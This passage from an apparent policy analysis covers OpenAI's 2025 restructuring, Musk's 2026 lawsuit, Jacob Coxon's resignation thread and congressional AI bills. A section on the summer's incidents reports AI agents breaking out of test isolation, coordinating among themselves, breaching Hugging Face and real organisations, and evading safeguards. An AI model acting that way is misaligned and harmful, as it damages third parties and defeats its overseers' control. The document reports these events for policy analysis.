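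The signatories also argued that the two attorneys general had their own reason to object, because the restructuring would reduce their power. The officials could hold OpenAI's directors to the mission as long as a charity ran the company, but they would lose most of that power to the shareholders once a PBC ran it.

They asked for answers to thirteen questions, such as who would own AGI if OpenAI built it, and what part investor pressure had played in the decision to restructure. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission, so they asked what had changed by September 2024. They also wanted the restructuring stopped and six safeguards preserved, including the cap on profits, the Charter's promise to assist a rival, and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Finally, they asked for a more independent board with its own staff and budget, and for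 the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of its decision.

OpenAI's main defence was that it had to compete for investors and staff with rivals that could offer ordinary shares. It argued that if nobody would fund the company, the charity's control of it would soon mean little. The signatories accepted that the structure had costs but replied that OpenAI had chosen them deliberately. They said that staying ahead would serve the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI in the lead than with one of its competitors, and that the strongest reason to think so was the nonprofit control OpenAI wanted to remove. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

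Their most practical point was that OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares required the nonprofit to give up control. The profit caps made the shares unusual, and OpenAI could have changed the caps alone. This point was supported when OpenAI later kept nonprofit control and dropped the caps. Altman called the compromise good enough for investors to be "happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

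### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with the two attorneys general. The subsidiary would still become a PBC, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder. In a letter to staff published with the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI was replacing the capped profits with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

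"Control" could mean several things. Until then the nonprofit had managed the business directly, but a controlling shareholder can normally do little more than choose the directors. Lovely reported that the finance chief of SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading OpenAI's latest funding round, told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view.

In a second letter to the attorneys general, dated 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) called the new plan a possible step in the right direction. The group pointed out that directors chosen by the nonprofit would still have to balance the mission against profit, because the law gives every PBC director the same duties. Replacing them would not help, since the new directors would have those duties too. The group therefore asked that the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, include a clause putting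 the mission first. It also asked that the nonprofit have enough power to enforce the clause, including by dismissing directors and executives.

In a letter to Bonta three days later, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation". Its lawyers were answering a separate coalition of more than fifty Californian nonprofits and community groups, and they suggested that the coalition's arguments echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Not For Private Gain told Lovely that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Several people who wrote the refused brief did work for competitors. OpenAI later subpoenaed some of its critics.

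### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions Jennings obtained. The most important is that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

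The organisers of the April letter counted 20 concessions in the agreements with the two states. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the December 2024 plan and is the source of most of the right-hand details below.

| What the signatories asked for in April 2025 | What the October terms provide | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | It appoints the PBC's directors, can dismiss them and can halt a model's release, but no longer manages the business | Partly |
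| The mission comes before profit | Only in decisions about safety and security | Partly |
| The attorneys general and others can enforce this | The attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit directors' duties and OpenAI's agreements with the states | Partly |
| Profit caps remain | OpenAI removed them; the nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and may receive more | No |
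| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing and assist a rival | The PBC adopted the Charter, but not in its certificate of incorporation | Partly |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit or a similar body | The nonprofit has no such right | No |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the business | Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts | Partly |
| The nonprofit's board has enough staff, money and information | It has access to the PBC's research, models, employees and support | Mostly |
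| The attorneys general supervise the changes | Executives meet their offices every quarter, and OpenAI must give notice of major changes | Mostly |
| Directors who undermined the board's decision leave | Nothing in the published terms | No |

Some of the "partly" answers matter more than others. The rule on safety decisions is a large gain, because the December plan would have left them to directors who balanced the mission against profit. The power to appoint directors is weaker than it looks, because nearly the same people sit on both boards, and they are unlikely to be strict in appointing and supervising themselves. At first, only one member of the nonprofit's board was not also a PBC director, and the terms required two within a year.

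The nonprofit's power to dismiss directors has a gap too. Two-thirds of the PBC's shareholders can also vote a director out, although *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes the nonprofit's authority to appoint and remove directors as exclusive. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, but they could use this power against a director who seemed too attached to the mission.

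The financial terms are the hardest to judge. In January 2025 the nonprofit was expected to get a stake worth about $30 billion, which was 19 per cent of the company at its latest valuation and 9 per cent at the valuation it was then seeking. The final 26 per cent is clearly better. However, the nonprofit's old right to all profits above the caps might have been worth far more if OpenAI had built AGI, and outsiders cannot calculate the loss because OpenAI has not published enough about the caps. The nonprofit will get additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this rewards the nonprofit for speed, even though its safety committee is meant to slow the company down.

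### How much the letter caused

OpenAI's restructuring counts as "a plan changed" on the five-grade scale. The change was large, and in May it matched the signatories' most prominent demand. But OpenAI was under many other pressures, and several of them are more likely than the letter to have caused the May decision.

Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports about the plan, and her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The office credits OpenAI's change of course to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI gives the same account. Both sides had reasons to say this, since officials like to take credit and OpenAI had reason to flatter regulators while it still needed their consent. But the account also fits OpenAI's incentives. The company had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the whole of a $40 billion investment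 round, so either office could have cost it billions of dollars by delaying.

It is unclear whether the letter changed what the attorneys general wanted. Eighteen days is a short time for it to persuade two state offices and for OpenAI to negotiate a new plan with them. OpenAI was also considering a form of nonprofit control two months before the letter, for its own reasons. As Not For Private Gain noted in May, the Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. Those rights would have helped to keep out Musk, who had just led a $97 billion bid for control of the company.

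Meta had also written to Bonta, urging him in December 2024 to block the conversion, as The News International reported. The Californian coalition wrote on 9 April, mainly to ask that the nonprofit get a fair price for what it gave up. The "civic leaders" whom OpenAI thanked were probably community groups like those in the coalition and the members of OpenAI's new advisory commission on philanthropy, since OpenAI's letter to Bonta discusses them together.

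Musk's lawsuit added to the pressure on OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers let some of his claims go ahead in the same order in which she refused the former employees' brief, and OpenAI announced its new plan a few days later. The plan kept the nonprofit in control, which weakened Musk's central accusation. Fortune (2025) described regulators, safety advocates, competitors and Musk as all pressing OpenAI at once, and the evidence does not show exactly how much each contributed to the reversal.

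There is a stronger case that the letters influenced some of the October terms. A rule that PBC directors must ignore shareholders when they make safety decisions is unusual, and it went into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where the group's second letter had asked for a mission-first clause. The adoption of the Charter also matches a specific request, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions". Capable state lawyers could have thought of both themselves, because the subsidiary's old operating agreement already put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit. Encode had also written about the Charter's promise in a brief filed in the same case as Jennings's own. Most likely, the attorneys general would have insisted on nonprofit control without the letter, and the letter helped them see how little the word "control" guaranteed.

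Bonta's treatment of Musk shows that it mattered who complained. Musk had asked to sue in the state's name, which California allows a private person to do only with the attorney general's permission. Bonta refused in a decision served on 14 April, which OpenAI promptly filed with the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk had not shown that the suit would benefit the public, and he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Three days after the decision, the signatories, who had no bid for the company, sent Bonta a similar complaint about the restructuring.

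### The trial of 2026

The states' approval did not end Musk's case. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). OpenAI answered that Musk was trying to "usurp" their authority (Swift, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*, 2025). OpenAI's defence now included the terms that critics had helped to obtain. In April 2026 the company wrote to the same two offices, asking them to investigate Musk for anti-competitive behaviour (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026).

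The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. In a lawsuit, unlike in a forum thread or an open letter, each side can question the other's witnesses under oath and force the other to hand over documents. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed* describes the most damaging document for OpenAI, a journal entry that Brockman wrote in November 2017. In it he acknowledged that the founders could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they planned to become a benefit corporation months later. Gonzalez Rogers had cited the entry in January when she allowed the case to go to trial.

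Altman admitted on the stand that he had "told the occasional lie", and five witnesses described him as dishonest. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said he had spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception. This testimony supports Markov's general view of Altman but does not establish that he lied about the exit agreements. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

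The evidence also hurt Musk. OpenAI argued that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself in 2017, on condition that he controlled it, and left when the others refused. Altman testified that he had worried about Musk's attempts to gain more control.

The case was decided on other grounds. On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, after the three-year limit. He said he had discovered only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion, how far OpenAI had moved from its mission. OpenAI replied that the for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first $1 billion had been public knowledge since 2019. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims.

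Anyone who had supported Musk in court therefore lost with him because of his timing, regardless of their own arguments. The former employees' brief could not have changed that, even if the judge had accepted it. Timing was not a problem for the attorneys general, because they were reviewing a transaction that had not yet happened.

A win for Musk could also have undone some of what the letter's signatories had gained. He wanted the court to reverse the restructuring, and The Next Web noted that a reversal would have made it unclear whether the states could still enforce their safety conditions.

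*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date when the time limit for suing expired was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeal courts seldom overturn such findings. The verdict left open whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to the public, and whether a donor may sue over such a promise at all. The usual legal view is that only the state can enforce it.

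## A public resignation: Jacob Coxon's thread, September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with almost no public profile, announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". The thread had more than 115 million views within a day, and within four days Anthropic's chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down. Three months later, Congress had not passed a law on the danger Coxon described.

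### 8 to 12 September

The Wall Street Journal published the story shortly before Coxon did. Amuse on X, a newsletter hostile to new AI regulation, has a minute-by-minute timeline of the first night, and readers can check most of it against the timestamps on X posts. The later entries below come mainly from Axios, Semafor and a Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

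| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 September, 7:46 pm | The Journal publishes its exclusive, with an interview |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| By about 8:19 pm | Three people at AI policy and forecasting groups have shared it with comments |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorses it |
| Wednesday 9 September, morning | Senator Bernie Sanders cites Coxon in support of a bill; the governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, comments 42 minutes later |
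| Wednesday, during the day | Senator Ted Cruz discusses the thread on television; OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
| Thursday 10 September | Anthropic says it wants to work with the industry on the pace of releases |
| Friday 11 September | Axios reports that dozens of members of Congress have called for urgent action |
| Saturday 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |

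Reports of the thread's reach differ because they date from different hours. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported nearly 76 million views "within hours". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, put the figure above 115 million on Wednesday evening, and Amuse on X put it above 123 million after 24 hours. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several.

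The reply from Hubinger, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, probably helped the thread as much as the Journal's story did. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted him as writing that Coxon was "correct" and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior people at AI companies tend to be more concerned.

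According to Reuters, the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings by staff of the two companies, and included members who seldom join debates about AI. Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence. But Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found no urgency among Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

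### What he claimed

Most of the thread was about the future. Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power, according to a long translation in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's article *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He told the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

He also criticised his employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought this was an arrogant gamble that a private company had no business taking for everyone else.

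Colleagues could confirm or deny one of his claims because it was about the present. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him in the original English as saying that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that many executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Hubinger and Marks largely confirmed this. Their support is good evidence that senior staff hold this belief, but much weaker evidence that it is true. Hubinger didn't confirm the date, since "the next decade" runs to 2036.

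Coxon produced no document and described no incident that either company had hidden. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", according to Amuse on X. He told Mills much the same, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip oversight steps. He still charged that neither company was acting responsibly, apparently because he thought joining the race was itself irresponsible. No record inside Anthropic could prove his forecast right or wrong, whereas a log file could settle the much smaller claim of the engineer who remembers a skipped safety test.

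His demands were vague too. He urged researchers at AI companies to use the moment to insist on different conditions. He was hopeful that US companies could agree on a pace, and thought that avoiding a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He didn't ask Anthropic to do anything by a particular date, so it's unclear exactly what would have satisfied him.

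### Amodei's essay and the other companies

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. In his essay he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. He also wanted regulation to bind any developer that refused to join, and discussed a government waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported his fear that, in as little as six to twelve months, AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet".

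Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators at OpenAI, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. A slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, which is a reason to discount Huang's view, though not to ignore it.

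The thread probably had more effect on when Amodei published than on what he thought. He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, so he already wanted some means of slowing down. By 12 September he also had to deal with a public statement by his own head of alignment science that the company had no plan.

On 16 October, five weeks after the essay, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval. The draft left out Amodei's ideas on pacing. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said these ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to put them into policy language (statement reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Does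 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That is a fair excuse so soon after the essay, but it will be less convincing if a later draft omits them too.

### The bills in Congress

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support one bill. They were the Republican majority leader John Thune, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Cruz. However, CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* noted that Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", so the thread did not start it.

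The thread may have sped up the Senate's AI safety bill for a few days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce it the following week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) added that the draft would let the government stop model releases and would override state AI laws.

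By 11 September the negotiators were disagreeing about how far the bill should go. On 29 September Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said the parties still had not agreed on the text, and that he was "frustrated by that".

Other bills went further on paper. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from mid-November, describes three that matter here:

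- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. They introduced it in September after the thread, but Amuse on X noted that they had announced it five days before Coxon resigned.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, called the thread "exhibit number 739" for passing it, which implies that he thought he had plenty of exhibits already.
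- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer, would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Democrats then won both chambers in the elections, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without its Republican co-author. Her new version would make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Coxon had warned about this, though OpenAI had raised the same concern that week. By 4 December there was still no consensus on what a final bill should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia,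 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Trump and the White House accord

President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes two of his posts. In one he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the danger of AI taking over was a hoax. In the other he wrote the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

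On 29 September, the day Semafor reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and does not rule out later regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. The companies promised something close to the first of Amodei's three steps but did not commit to slowing down. The accord may have made a law less urgent, because a senator who doubted the bill could now say that the industry was already acting.

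| What happened | Grade on the five-grade scale | What it owed to the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement, and Amodei's partial agreement | A reply | Nearly everything |
| Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators | A plan changed, if they keep the promises | Probably the timing |
| The White House accord | A plan changed, at most | Some pressure, alongside other causes |
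| The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | None; the talks stalled before they agreed a text | A few days of momentum |
| The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill introduced | Publicity; its sponsors had already announced it |
| California's law on AI auditors, signed on 9 September | A law enacted | Nothing; the legislature had to pass it before the governor could sign |

### The summer's incidents

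Coxon's thread followed a summer of alarming news about AI. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026) reported on 26 August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 9 September, the day after the thread, the company published a detailed report on its incidents and said that a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no others as severe.

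There were smaller causes as well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention on the Sunday before the thread, according to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. On the day of the thread, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which made it harder to doubt that AI was advancing quickly.

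That week, Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company about reports of agents evading safeguards. Neither letter depended on anything Coxon had revealed. OpenAI called for mandatory rules less than a day after the thread, but that call also followed its own agents' misconduct.

An earlier resignation is a rough test of what the thread could have done on its own. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a warning that the "world is in peril". He worked at the same company as Coxon, in a more relevant job, but his similar warning led to no comparable response in Congress. The comparison is imperfect, because Sharma's words were vaguer and no serving colleague of Hubinger's rank is known to have backed him within hours. Still, the summer's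 incidents are the most obvious difference between February and September.

The incidents can't fully explain the response either. Lawmakers had known about the Hugging Face breach for seven weeks and had responded mostly with letters to OpenAI. The much larger wave of statements began within 15 hours of the thread, and many of the speakers named Coxon. Most likely, people believed his warning because of the breach, and the warning then made the breach frightening to them. Trahan cited both causes in one sentence: "Safety researchers are resigning, powerful AI models are breaking out of their labs". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies also cited both in a letter to senators on 16 September (ARI, 2026).

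### Objections to Coxon

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, which weakens anything he might say about how the company is run. His short time there is less of a problem for what he reported about his colleagues' beliefs, because he had spent about three years at the two companies and his colleagues could contradict him. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, so he had seen how fast models were improving. He had less direct experience of safety work, so Hubinger is the better witness on that subject.

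He also gave up less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any shares vest, and he left two months before that. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had been ready to lose shares he had already earned at OpenAI. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised it at least as harshly as Anthropic. All this makes it likely that he meant what he wrote.

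David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, attacked the way the thread spread. The people who shared it in the first 15 minutes were Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. The newsletter Amuse on X took up the argument and examined their organisations' funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, had recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's first large funding round. The newsletter listed a third grant, to the AI Policy Institute, but didn't explain how the institute is connected to Wildeford's AI Policy Network. It acknowledged that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

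Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave in this way. The evidence offered is a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics, and a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Even Amuse on X conceded that these fit either explanation. The Hindustan Times profile, based partly on interviews with people who knew him, makes a plot less likely. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" with ordinary concerns, and a friend who thought pretraining was dangerous had once tried and failed to talk him out of it.

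Coxon said that he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. According to Amuse on X, he told the television presenter Bret Baier that he had worked with no one. Both statements can be true only if "worked with" refers to planning the resignation and not to getting help with announcing it. The first account is more believable because in it he admits what his critics allege. Admirers and opponents both call him a "whistleblower", but he rejects the label, saying that he revealed no company secrets and only said publicly what researchers say among themselves.

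Sacks's complaint about coordination reflects a suspicion that large companies would gain from regulation, and he thinks the ultimate target is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. A rule that a developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would automatically rule these out, and large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. This is a serious argument about what a law should say, and lawmakers should test any bill against it, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. It also implies that Anthropic would ask for strict rules, yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised the company's October draft for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

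### Telling a newspaper first

The Journal had interviewed Coxon and published its story 18 minutes before he posted, so he must have arranged the story in advance. Amuse on X guessed that the paper had meant to publish at the same time as Coxon but published a few minutes early.

Arranging a story with a reporter is weak evidence of a stunt, because sincere people want to be heard too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of people who resign sincerely and want attention would call a reporter first, and that 90 per cent of people staging a stunt would. A call to a reporter then multiplies the odds of a stunt by 1.125. A reader who had put the chance of a stunt at 10 per cent would raise it to about 11 per cent.

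The Journal's story also gave readers a reason to believe that Coxon existed and worked where he claimed to. His account on X had almost no history, and anyone could have opened one under his name, but the paper had interviewed him before he posted. Anthropic did not comment immediately, but it could have denied employing him. The engineer with the skipped test would gain even more from calling a reporter first, because the reporter could look for a second person who was in the meeting.

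Preparation does make the thread's hundred million views weaker evidence of a spontaneous public response than many people assumed, because a national newspaper and several professional advocates started the response. Their early posts should count as publicity for the thread, not as independent confirmation of it. Hubinger's reply is different, because he gave his own probability, under his own name, for an embarrassing claim about his employer. No one has produced evidence that he knew about the thread beforehand, and he would have taken the same risk if he had.

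### Jan Leike's thread, May 2024

When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he had much more authority than Coxon. He was one of the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. On 17 May 2024, two days after announcing his departure, he explained his reasons in a thread on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research.

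The last of these complaints was specific enough to check. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and Fortune soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Altman replied to the thread, saying Leike was right and OpenAI had "a lot more to do". On 28 May the company announced a new board safety committee that included Altman. On the five-grade scale, Leike certainly got a reply, and he may have changed a plan. It is hard to credit him alone for the committee, because Vox published its first story about OpenAI's exit agreements on the same day as his thread.

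Leike's thread had far less effect in Washington than Coxon's. The News International wrote that Congress ignored Leike and other early critics, which is an exaggeration, since a Senate subcommittee heard from former OpenAI staff in September 2024. But senators weren't quoting Leike within a day, as they were Coxon. Part of the reason is that Leike described a dispute over computing power inside one company, which OpenAI's managers could fix but which means little to a member of Congress. Anyone can understand Coxon's "kill us all", and politicians could repeat it on television.

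Coxon was working at OpenAI when Leike left. He later said that he noticed members of its safety team resigning but assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. He stayed for about two more years.

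## Testimony to legislators: the US Senate in 2024 and New York City in 2026

On 5 October 2026, almost four weeks after his thread, Jacob Coxon repeated his warning in person to the New York City Council. The thread had been viewed more than 115 million times on X, but that did not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to answer questions. A legislature can order people to appear, and four AI companies sent staff to testify at the same hearing as Coxon. In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee had heard four critics with inside experience of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but no one representing those companies.

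### How a hearing works

In Congress, a committee's chair invites witnesses, usually leaving some places for the ranking member, the most senior member from the other party, to fill. A critic can ask the committee's staff for a chance to testify, but the committee doesn't have to invite her. It is easier to testify before New York's City Council, which normally also hears members of the public who sign up to speak.

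Senate rules normally require a witness to file a written statement at least a day in advance. At the hearing, the witness reads a shorter version and then takes questions. Members can send more questions afterwards, known as questions for the record, and the witness answers in writing. The printed record of one 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists a prepared statement and written answers from Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. Printing is slow, and the record of an April 2024 hearing on election deepfakes, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), came out the following year.

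A committee can take testimony with or without an oath. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2024 hearing, asked all four witnesses to swear to tell the truth, which he called the subcommittee's custom (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). A witness who knowingly lies to Congress under oath about something material commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. A separate law on false statements covers congressional investigations even without an oath. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees. In New York State, the maximum sentence for false sworn testimony is seven years. Prosecutors seldom bring such cases, partly because they must prove that the witness knew the statement was false.

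An oath therefore adds more credibility to claims about what a company did than to forecasts. Swearing to a prediction that humanity will lose control of AI makes it hardly more believable than posting it online, because no prosecutor could convict a witness over an honest forecast. Swearing that a company left its best model open to theft is riskier for the witness, because the company's records could contradict it.

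If someone declines an invitation to testify, a legislature can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. Anyone who defies a congressional subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt, and New York City's council can ask a state judge to enforce its subpoenas. A subpoena sometimes helps a willing witness too, because many confidentiality agreements make an exception for legally compelled testimony, and an employer has a weaker complaint against someone who had no choice.

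### Four insiders at the Senate

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, the ranking Republican, convened the hearing on 17 September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. It was their subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office.

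Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when it briefly dismissed Sam Altman. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she described a gap in expectations. Officials often took talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for science fiction or marketing, while many people inside the leading companies thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of the same people thought it could be extremely dangerous. At some companies, she wrote, the launch date determined how much safety work got done. She made six main requests:

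- transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI systems
- public money for research on measuring AI and making it safe
- independent audits, with a federal authority to license the auditors
- legal protection for whistleblowers
- more technical experts in government
- clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm.

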